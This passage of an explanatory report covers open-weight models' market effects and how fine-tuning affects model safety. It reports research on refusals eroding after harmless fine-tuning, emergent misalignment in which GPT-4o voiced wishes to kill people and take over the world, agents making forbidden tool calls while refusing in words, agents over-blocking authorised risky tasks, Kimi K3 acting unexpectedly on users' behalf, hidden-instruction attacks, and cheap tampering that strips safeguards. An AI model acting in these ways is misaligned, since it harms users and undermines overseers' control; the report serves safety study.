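| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount after both releases, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, so Taboga thinks investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than expected. Moonshot made no comparable claim about K3 and priced it close to the leading closed models. Investors therefore learned mainly that there was another strong supplier, which was worst for companies selling similar products.

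Zhipu (also called Z.ai) was such a company. Its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index until K3 came out. MiniMax had the only open model that accepted both images and video. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares barely moved.

Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these price changes. Both periods fell in an earnings season, when many companies report their profits. The July period also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. These events could have added to a release's effect on prices or offset part of it, so the effect could be smaller or larger than the price changes. Taboga also describes the choice of dates as somewhat arbitrary.

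Zhipu's 35% fall is still hard to explain by general market news, since the S&P 500 fell only 1.5%. The evidence for a contrast between the two releases is weaker, because the comparison has no January 2025 share prices for Zhipu or MiniMax and so cannot show whether R1 would have hurt them just as badly. Taboga's explanation also does not easily account for Alphabet and Meta, which fell further than Nvidia in July despite having enormous businesses outside AI models.

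Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, although investors had apparently feared after R1 that demand for chips would fall. Taboga attributes the increase partly to cheaper tokens, which led people to use far more of them, and partly to reasoning models and agents, which need more tokens per task. Closed developers were also buying chips throughout, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of open weights on Nvidia, but it suggests that a cheap open-weight model needn't reduce a chipmaker's sales.

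### What customers buy besides the weights

Taboga argues that open weights move profits from one kind of company to another without eliminating them. Customers usually buy a working service, and the weights are only one part of it. The rest includes software that lets the model use tools and recover from failures, search systems that find current information, and enough machines to answer quickly. A bank or hospital may also need a supplier that commits by contract to security and data-handling terms.

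Companies that already have these things can profit from a cheaper model. A company that sells only access to a model has less protection when a similar one becomes free.

Taboga thinks this favours the large American developers, which also have established customers and records of their past conversations. But open weights may let other companies supply the same things. A bank that wants a contract can get one from a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model. The most useful data may also belong to a specialist such as Fin, which trains on its own customers' support conversations. The original developer of Fin's base model never sees these. Some of the advantages Taboga describes may therefore go to companies like Amazon and Salesforce rather than to closed developers.

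Open-source software offers a precedent. In the 1990s, software companies feared that free programs would destroy their profits, but many instead earned money from services around them. Microsoft came to support Linux on its cloud, Amazon built cloud services around open-source programs it didn't own, and Oracle acquired the company that developed the free database MySQL. Free web server software also helped the commercial internet grow, which increased demand for paid databases and cloud computing.

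Taboga points out two limits to the comparison. Companies that spend heavily on training release open-weight models for commercial reasons, whereas volunteers wrote much of the early open-source software. Some software companies also lost badly when a free product replaced their main one. An AI developer also has to pay for a new training run every few months to stay competitive, so a base model without other income behind it is in a weaker position than a program that volunteers can keep improving.

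Investors may still be willing to pay for those training runs. Shortly after releasing K3, Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its June annual recurring revenue of $300 million. That valuation makes sense only if investors expect Moonshot to earn much more later, from its subscriptions and API or from something it hasn't yet sold.

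### Which base models people build on

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, according to Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506. Qwen's total was 2.6 times that of all Meta's models, which implies about 58,000 for Meta, and was growing by 180 to 210 a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reported that Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026), but that figure may include derivatives published elsewhere or use a looser definition.

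The third-largest source in Hugging Face's count was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Many of these are versions of Qwen, so counting by publisher probably understates the size of the Qwen family.

American companies also build on Chinese models. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open-weight releases with more than 100 billion parameters were modified versions of Chinese ones, 华尔街见闻 reports. The main American models of that size with an original base were Inkling, the Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. Some of the modified versions had new training, while others were only compressed, converted to another file format or adapted to particular chips. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in that period, many optimised for their own hardware.

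These counts are a poor measure of use, because a derivative that a student published and abandoned counts as much as one that thousands of companies run. Of all the models on Hugging Face, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The counts also leave out derivatives that companies keep private, as Fin does with its models.

### Measuring concentration by downloads

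Download counts are a better measure of use than derivative counts, but they need careful cleaning. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

Old models still looked too popular because automated software repeatedly downloads some of them without putting them to use. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This removes much of the false activity, but it also excludes companies that are still using a two-year-old model. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough.

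The study found that concentration fell and then began to rise again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share shrank after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted to produce particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. In the year to August 2025, the two together had 14% of downloads of models less than a year old.

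Longpre and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 corresponds to the usual 10,000. Their starting values for 2021 are about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these look reversed, because the developer index couldn't have been above 0.36 if the three largest developers had no more than 60% between them. Swapping the figures gives about 3,000 for developers on the usual scale, which is highly concentrated, and 6,000 for countries, which is consistent with the United States having more than 60% of downloads.

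The result also depends on who gets credit for a derivative. Three groups that mainly compress and repackage other developers' models, including the community behind the LM Studio app, had more than 22% of recent downloads. If a user downloads their compressed copy of Qwen, the download can count for either the repackager or Alibaba, Qwen's developer. Longpre and colleagues credited the base model's developer when they tracked market shares over time.

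If ten companies each sell 10% of the customer service agents in a country, the index for that market is 10 × 10², or 1,000, which is low. If eight of the companies build on Qwen and two on Llama, the index by base model is 80² + 20², or 6,800. Free weights can therefore make the market for agents more competitive while most of the agents depend on one developer's work.

### More sellers, but a few common suppliers

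Open weights probably increase the number of companies that can sell a good AI product, as in the bargaining example. Download data also suggest wider participation. Companies' share of downloads was 69% up to 2022 and fell to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. However, these figures measure downloads on one website, and many of those individuals earn nothing from their models.

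Competition among base models is much harsher. Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, writes that only the most successful open models get any adoption. The open market has far more developers than the closed one, where he counts four substantive suppliers, but it can still be that only a few succeed. He expects many small and mid-sized developers to move into niches or change their business.

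Alibaba's large share of derivative models gives it less power than a closed developer with the same share would have, because other hosts can serve the same weights. A high concentration index for base models therefore overstates the risk that customers will pay high prices.

However, Alibaba can keep its next model closed, as it did with Qwen4-Max. Existing derivatives would still work but would gradually fall behind. Their makers could switch to DeepSeek or another base, as long as other developers were still releasing good models. If several of the main developers stopped at about the same time, thousands of fine-tuners would have few new base models to choose from.

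Dependence on chips and clouds is harder to escape, because fine-tuners still need hardware to run the models they download. Even Fin rents its machines, and most fine-tuners are much smaller. Profits from chips and clouds could also shrink if more suppliers appear. Taboga mentions Chinese chipmakers as possible competitors if they can produce at sufficient scale. For now, free weights seem to have reduced concentration more among sellers of AI products than among suppliers of the chips and cloud services those products need.

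### Why derivatives may share flaws

A common base model can also give many products the same weakness. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour most on tasks like those in the new training data, so training a model on refund requests is unlikely to fix an unrelated fault. A compressed copy gets no new training, so it should keep most of the original's faults.

Suppose 100 companies sell agents, and any base model has a 1% chance of containing a certain serious flaw that fine-tuning doesn't remove. If every company uses a different base, one of the 100 products will have the flaw on average, and it's extremely unlikely that ten will. If they all share one base, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no product has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. Buying from two companies that share a base therefore gives a customer no protection against the flaw.

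A shared base model also has an advantage, because more people examine it and a company that finds a flaw can warn the others. The warning is useful only to companies that know which base their supplier used, and Fin has refused to say. Flaws have also become harder to trace to their origin. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

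Moonshot has acknowledged that Kimi K3 can be too proactive when a request is ambiguous and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Models derived from K3 could inherit this fault. Running K3 on a trusted company's servers would keep the data away from Moonshot but wouldn't change this behaviour, because it comes from the weights. Further training might reduce it, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

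The evidence for shared flaws is therefore mostly indirect. Derivative counts show that many models have a common origin, but not how many faults they share. A direct test would give the same ambiguous requests to K3, a sample of its derivatives and some unrelated models of similar ability. If the derivatives made K3's mistakes much more often than the unrelated models did, that would be good evidence of inheritance.

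## What does fine-tuning do to an agent's behaviour?

Fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The drop in refusals can be large or negligible, and some models become safer. Agents add a further risk, because a model may say it refuses a request and still carry it out. Fine-tuners can prevent or repair much of the damage with only a small loss in task performance, but few people who publish derivative models report paying any attention to safety.

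### Why training on one task affects others

A language model uses the same weights for ordinary tasks and for refusing harmful requests, so fine-tuning it to answer questions about refunds can also change how it responds to a request to forge a receipt. If nothing in the refund conversations rewards refusing, the model can become less likely to refuse without any effect on its training score. Researchers call the loss of an earlier skill during later training catastrophic forgetting.

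Refusals are especially vulnerable to fine-tuning because they depend heavily on their first few words. Each token depends on the ones before it, so once the model has written "I cannot", a refusal usually follows. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that all of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals on a web-browsing test began with "I cannot". They then trained the model on examples of completed web tasks, in which the answer begins directly with the work. Afterwards, the model gave a high probability to such openings even when the task was harmful.

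It is still a little surprising that unrelated training should weaken safety, because safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in which the weights can move, and a random change in a space with billions of dimensions would almost certainly miss them. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested this on a multilingual model. Random changes as large as the fine-tuning update caused no detectable rise in unsafe answers in Korean, while the update itself raised the rate by 14.1 percentage points. So the size of the change alone can't explain the damage.

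*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Training may at first avoid the sensitive directions, but the slope it follows changes as the weights move, which can bend its path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the drift into those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of the drift. Early in training, the harm therefore grows at least with the fourth power of time. At that rate, training for twice as long does sixteen times the harm. This would explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly. But the result holds only if the new task is linked to the sensitive directions in a particular way, so it doesn't show that every fine-tune does harm.

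The geometry isn't settled either. Springer and colleagues argue that small movements in the sensitive directions have large effects, which makes safety brittle. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that safety training leaves the model's internal representation of danger fairly stable, and that harmless fine-tuning mainly disrupts the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal. If that is right, the model still has the information it needs to refuse, and repairing it should be easier than retraining from scratch.

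Fine-tuning can make a model less safe without making it worse at everything, so general damage may not explain why a model refuses less reliably. *Lost in Refusal* also trained a model called Tiny Aya Global to write one-sentence news summaries. The summaries improved, but the model's rate of unsafe answers in Korean still rose by 4.5 points.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues. They compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20, according to a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024). They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights closed did not prevent the attack. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened refusals, though by less.

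Later studies found that models became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on the kind of data a business might use. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. On a test of harmful requests, the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal details.

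*SafeTune* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began answering requests such as how to make illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a company that tested only medical accuracy would have seen little change.

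Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026) found much less damage from ordinary data. They fine-tuned two Llama models and a Qwen model on 1,000 general-purpose examples, then had another model grade the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one standard test, the average scores were between 1.00 and 1.13. They then rewrote the harmless training requests to sound risky enough that the original model often refused them, but kept the same harmless answers. Training on these examples raised the averages to between 2.08 and 2.82. Training on openly harmful data raised them to about 4.6 or 4.7.

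One explanation is that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals by teaching it to answer requests it would previously have refused. This behaviour would spread to harmful requests if the model initially refused enough of the training requests and no superficial cue let it learn a narrower lesson. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% of the requests in one dataset and 91% of those in another. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, which had a predictable cue, and 69% after training on the second, which had none. Each post-training figure comes from a single run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

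A hospital or security company could create such a dataset by accident. Its staff ask legitimate questions about overdoses or malware, a cautious model refuses some of them, and the organisation trains the model to answer. Screening the data for harmful content wouldn't help, because a safety filter flagged none of Wang and colleagues' rewritten examples. But the explanation is probably incomplete, because the models trained on booking-support messages also lost most of their strong refusals, and few of those messages sound dangerous.

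### Some fine-tuned models become safer

In other studies, fine-tuning did not change safety in a consistent direction. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several types of adapter on four model families, and only Gemma became significantly less safe on average. Llama was the most robust, which is hard to reconcile with the large losses in the clinical Llama. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested published medical models and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

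The choice of test accounts for some of the disagreement. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that models frequently improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that the measured harm also changed, often substantially, with the random seed, the length of training and the randomness of the model's answers. A change of a few points on one test is therefore weak evidence either way, though a 30-point drop, like the clinical model's, is harder to dismiss.

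### Emergent misalignment

In the studies above, models became too willing to do what a user asked. Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. A version trained on secure code did not. They first reported the result in 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

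One explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour share a direction inside the model, so training it to behave badly when writing code also makes it behave badly on other tasks.

The effect is real but less common than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

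Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each open-weight model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions. They counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure copy did significantly worse than its secure copy, so that any harm from training on code in general would not count.

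GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, while three others showed it in one.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few steps and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the task, though the figures in the two worst cases were 75% and 87%. OpenAI doesn't give customers these intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

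Early stopping takes little extra effort, and this is good evidence that it works. But "2 of 12" probably understates the risk. The two affected models both have more than 200 billion parameters, and the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are several times larger. Insecure code also seems to be a fairly weak trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. Early stopping also requires fine-tuners to test the saved copies on subjects unrelated to the task, which few will do unless they already suspect a problem.

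Fine-tuning can misalign small models too. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They asked it about ordinary, unrelated images and scored its misalignment from 0 to 100. With a small adapter, the model scored 39 on questions with images and 1 on questions without them, so a text-only test would have missed nearly all of the misalignment. With a larger adapter, the scores were 71 and 41. The scores reflect the worst of three answers to each question, so typical answers were better. Further training on harmless examples removed much, but not all, of the misalignment.

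### What fine-tuned agents do with tools

Hahm and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects models' actions. They trained models on records of successfully completed web or coding tasks, with no harmful examples, then tested them on separate sets of ordinary and harmful tasks. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
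|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, coding | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

After fine-tuning, every model completed more ordinary tasks and more harmful ones. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of safety, but part of it may be greater competence. Qwen refused more harmful web tasks, yet it completed four times as many as before, presumably because it had learned to use a browser. Llama refused less than half as many of these tasks as before, so competence can't fully explain its results. On the coding tests, all five models refused less often.

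A base model may therefore do well on an agent safety test only because it is not capable enough to do harm. Fine-tuning removes that protection even if it leaves the safety training intact, so a deployer needs to test the finished agent.

Removing harmful examples from the training data may not prevent fine-tuning from making an agent misbehave. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on artificial records of tool use, then put it in test scenarios that gave it a reason to leak information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. The rate rose to about 24% after training on records that included harmful actions, and was about the same when the researchers filtered those actions out. Training on records written to be harmless from the start still raised it to 15.5%. The study describes the misalignment as narrow, appearing only in specific settings.

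### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Safety training mostly teaches a model what to say. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether this carries over to actions in six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. They gave the models tools for jobs in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked them to do forbidden things. All six sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. Even under a system prompt that told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in roughly 5% of the harmful requests.

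Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model that opened a file and then declined to pass on its contents would therefore count as having refused in words and acted anyway. Opening the file is still a failure if the model was not authorised to do so, but a smaller one than exporting the data.

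An agent's behaviour depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the files, emails and web pages that an agent would read while working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 40.0% of cases on one agent framework and 48.6% on another.

Refusing more often doesn't always make an agent better. *AgentBoundary* (2026) varied whether a task looked risky and, separately, whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. An agent that blocks every large refund would protect a retailer from refund fraud but drive away customers.

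*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can't solve this problem at all. For example, whether a refund is harmful depends on what the retailer allowed, and the model may not see that information. The paper concludes that limits on an agent's permissions have to be imposed from outside the model. This is convincing when nobody has told the agent the rules. But if the rules are in its instructions or appear during the task, training can still teach it to look for and follow them.

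*ToolHazard* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It trained two small Qwen3 models in simulated environments where attackers tried to hijack the agent, and gave full reward only when the agent finished the task without being hijacked. Both models became more secure and completed more ordinary tasks, including on a test other researchers built.

### Safety training can also last

Plaut (2026) found in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* that agents kept most of their safety through later training, which Plaut had expected to erode it. The experiments used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent should work out that it mustn't delete important files.

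All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested did poorly at first because they tended to act immediately instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained four of them to be safer, then to be more helpful. Both rounds of training used pairs of attempts at a task and taught the model to prefer the better attempt.

Persistence is the share of the gain from safety training that remains after later helpfulness training, measured against a model given helpfulness training alone. Suppose a model scores 1.0 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.0 after safety training alone, and 1.84 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. It has kept 0.84 of the 1.0-point gain, or 84%, which is the average Plaut found.

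Plaut measured careful action on mostly legitimate requests, so this result is consistent with the studies in which refusals fell sharply. The training method may also have helped, because it penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, which in the second round was the safety-trained model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. Both rounds also used the same kind of task, whereas a company's data may have little in common with the original developer's safety training.

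Plaut also found a nearly linear trade-off between safety and helpfulness, even when training rewarded both. *ToolHazard* found no trade-off, perhaps because ignoring an attacker's instructions also helps an agent finish its task. In Plaut's tasks, the safe choice is often to stop and ask, which leaves the task unfinished.

### Checking the derivatives on Hugging Face

Most of these experiments use models that researchers trained themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked at models that people publish. In January 2026 they took the four base models of one to two billion parameters with the most derivatives on Hugging Face, and collected 2,688 of those derivatives. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,298 whose descriptions, known as model cards, mentioned fine-tuning or safety. A language model then read each card.

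Only 147 of the 1,298 cards (11%) documented any safety-related aim or measure, while 1,067 stated the task. The share was similar for derivatives of two larger models, at 14% and 11%. These figures may overstate attention to safety, because a statement that the model no longer refuses requests also appears to count as mentioning safety.

Han and Takahashi then picked a varied set of derivatives by hand and tested them against the official versions on 15 benchmarks.

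| Average change from the official version, in points | Seven Llama 3.2 1B derivatives and the raw base model | Four Qwen3 1.7B derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Resistance to cyber misuse | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The Llama average includes the raw model from before Meta's instruction and safety training. That model isn't a derivative in the usual sense, and without it the average loss of safety is 3.1 points. The Qwen derivatives kept their safety but refused far more harmless requests. In both families, the derivatives lost more general ability than safety.

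Model cards poorly predicted how much safety a model lost. One Llama derivative whose card described training on a content-safety dataset lost 14.2 points of safety, while another whose maker had deliberately removed refusals lost 1.9. The samples were small and hand-picked, so the averages may not hold for Hugging Face as a whole. The tests also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, and the losses could be larger without that prompt.

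Better documentation would help only if people retest the model after each change. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that they often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that applies to a single release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to replace the card with new test results.

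### Keeping or restoring safety

Fine-tuners can add their own safeguards before, during or after training, separately from any that the original developer built in before release. The simplest approach is to change the training data, for example by mixing in examples of refusals. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), some developers of agents combine refusals of harmful requests with full records of harmless tasks, so that the model learns when to act as well as when to stop. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) instead selects training examples to control side effects outside the task.

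During training, a fine-tuner can freeze the weights that matter most for safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's average harm score across four kinds of attack was 53.8. Freezing 10% of the weights reduced the score to 34.0. Freezing half reduced it to 18.4, but left much less of the model free to learn the new task.

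Information about safety is hard to isolate because it is spread over many weights. Kim and colleagues therefore rewrite each table of weights in new coordinates, chosen by recording the model's internal activity on harmful requests paired with refusals. In these coordinates, fewer numbers carry most of the information about safety. Freezing 10% of the rewritten weights reduced the harm score to 14.7, lower than the score from freezing half of the original weights.

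Repairing a model's safety after fine-tuning can take seconds. One method compares two versions of a model to estimate the change in weights that makes it safer, then adds part of that change to the fine-tuned model. In Han and Takahashi's version, they extract a small adapter once from the official model and can then attach it to any derivative. Hahm and colleagues instead start each of the agent's responses with a sentence that encourages it to refuse harmful tasks, which leaves the weights unchanged. They generate candidate sentences with another model and keep the one that best balances refusals and task success.

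| Method | Effect on safety | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Schreiber and Goldstein) | No significant emergent misalignment | Keeps 93% of what the model learned |
| Adding back a safety change, clinical Llama (*SafeTune*) | Refusals rise from 57.5% to 72.0% | Medical score falls from 50.6% to 50.0% |
| Safety adapter, Llama 3.2 1B (Han and Takahashi) | Safety score rises by 8.5 points | Little change in general ability |
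| Opening sentence (Hahm and colleagues) | Refusals rise by about 68 points on web tasks and 45 on coding | Task success falls by 1.8 points |

Safety repairs have small side effects when someone has tuned the method carefully. When *SafeTune* added the whole safety change to the clinical model instead of a fifth of it, refusals fell to 13.5% and the medical score fell to 20.7%, worse than guessing on four-option questions. When Hahm and colleagues made their web agent begin every response with "I can't", it refused every harmful task, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Han and Takahashi's adapter had sharper trade-offs on Qwen, whose derivatives already refused too much. A fine-tuner therefore has to test a repair on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound risky, and the task itself.

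## Can a developer build in behaviour that survives fine-tuning?

Developers can make some knowledge slow to restore, but no known method reliably keeps a model refusing once someone sets out to retrain it. The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Even then, someone with the right data and some skill may be able to weaken the safeguard with only about $50 of computing.

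### Refusals, missing knowledge and dispositions

Tamper resistance is how much data, computing power and skill it takes to undo a safeguard trained into the weights. It depends on what the developer wants to preserve, which could be a refusal of certain requests, the lack of some ability, or a disposition such as checking with the user before deleting files.

A refusal is easy to undo because the knowledge needed to answer is still in the weights. If a model refuses to help forge a receipt, its weights usually still encode what a receipt looks like. Retraining only has to replace the refusal with an answer, and a few examples can do that, which is why ten were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo.

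If a model never learned a thousand facts about a subject, no single rule will supply them, and a model that is merely willing to answer will make things up. Someone has to collect the facts and train the model on them until it retains them.

It is harder to tell whether dispositions survive fine-tuning. A developer may need many examples to instil one, but a person who wants the opposite behaviour doesn't need rare facts to remove it.

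Someone has to remove a model's safeguard only once, because they can publish the modified model for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### How long refusals last

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge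 and reasoning.

These are worst-case results, because Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each kind of tampering and kept the most harmful result. That is the right measure for a model anyone can download, since an attacker needs only one setting that works. But a high score doesn't prove that the model's answers would help someone do harm. When the researchers removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose through tampering, some models scored as very harmful but may no longer have been capable enough to give useful answers.

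Researchers often report that the safeguards they design withstand thousands of steps of retraining. But when other teams test the same kinds of safeguard, even the best fail after several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One reason is that designers usually train a model to resist a narrow set of attacks, so it can fail against others.

### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) tested whether a model resists retraining better if it never learns the dangerous material. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One used unfiltered text, and the others used text without documents related to biological threats.

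The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary. About 92% of documents had fewer and stayed in the training data. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and put back harmless ones, such as advice to cover your cough. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

The stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged. This removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final phase. The looser version used the second stage in the final phase and removed 5.0% of that phase's data.

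O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public test of fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. When the test didn't show the four possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did better when it showed the answers, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning didn't measurably drop.

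The researchers then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

The effects of filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge by accident.

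The models were small by current standards (Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters) and had not been trained as chat assistants. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from practical laboratory work.

### What the retraining costs

The ten thousand steps used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number the models were pretrained on. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full run would take close to ten hours on a single data-centre chip and cost about $50 at $5 an hour. If the work divided evenly, 40 chips could finish in 15 minutes for the same price.

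Maiwald and colleagues say this is enough to recover the lost performance, but the filtered models were still behind at that point, so full recovery would cost more. Even ten times as much computing would cost only $500.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good retraining data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the computing, and need a lot of expert help. The biology test and its documents belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. Data on real threats might be even harder to assemble. The cost and difficulty would deter a hobbyist more than a well-funded group, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle they are.

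### Does filtering work better in larger models?

In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering training data for protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of proteins much as other language models predict words. Biologists usually release these models with open weights, and some developers already leave viruses out. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins.

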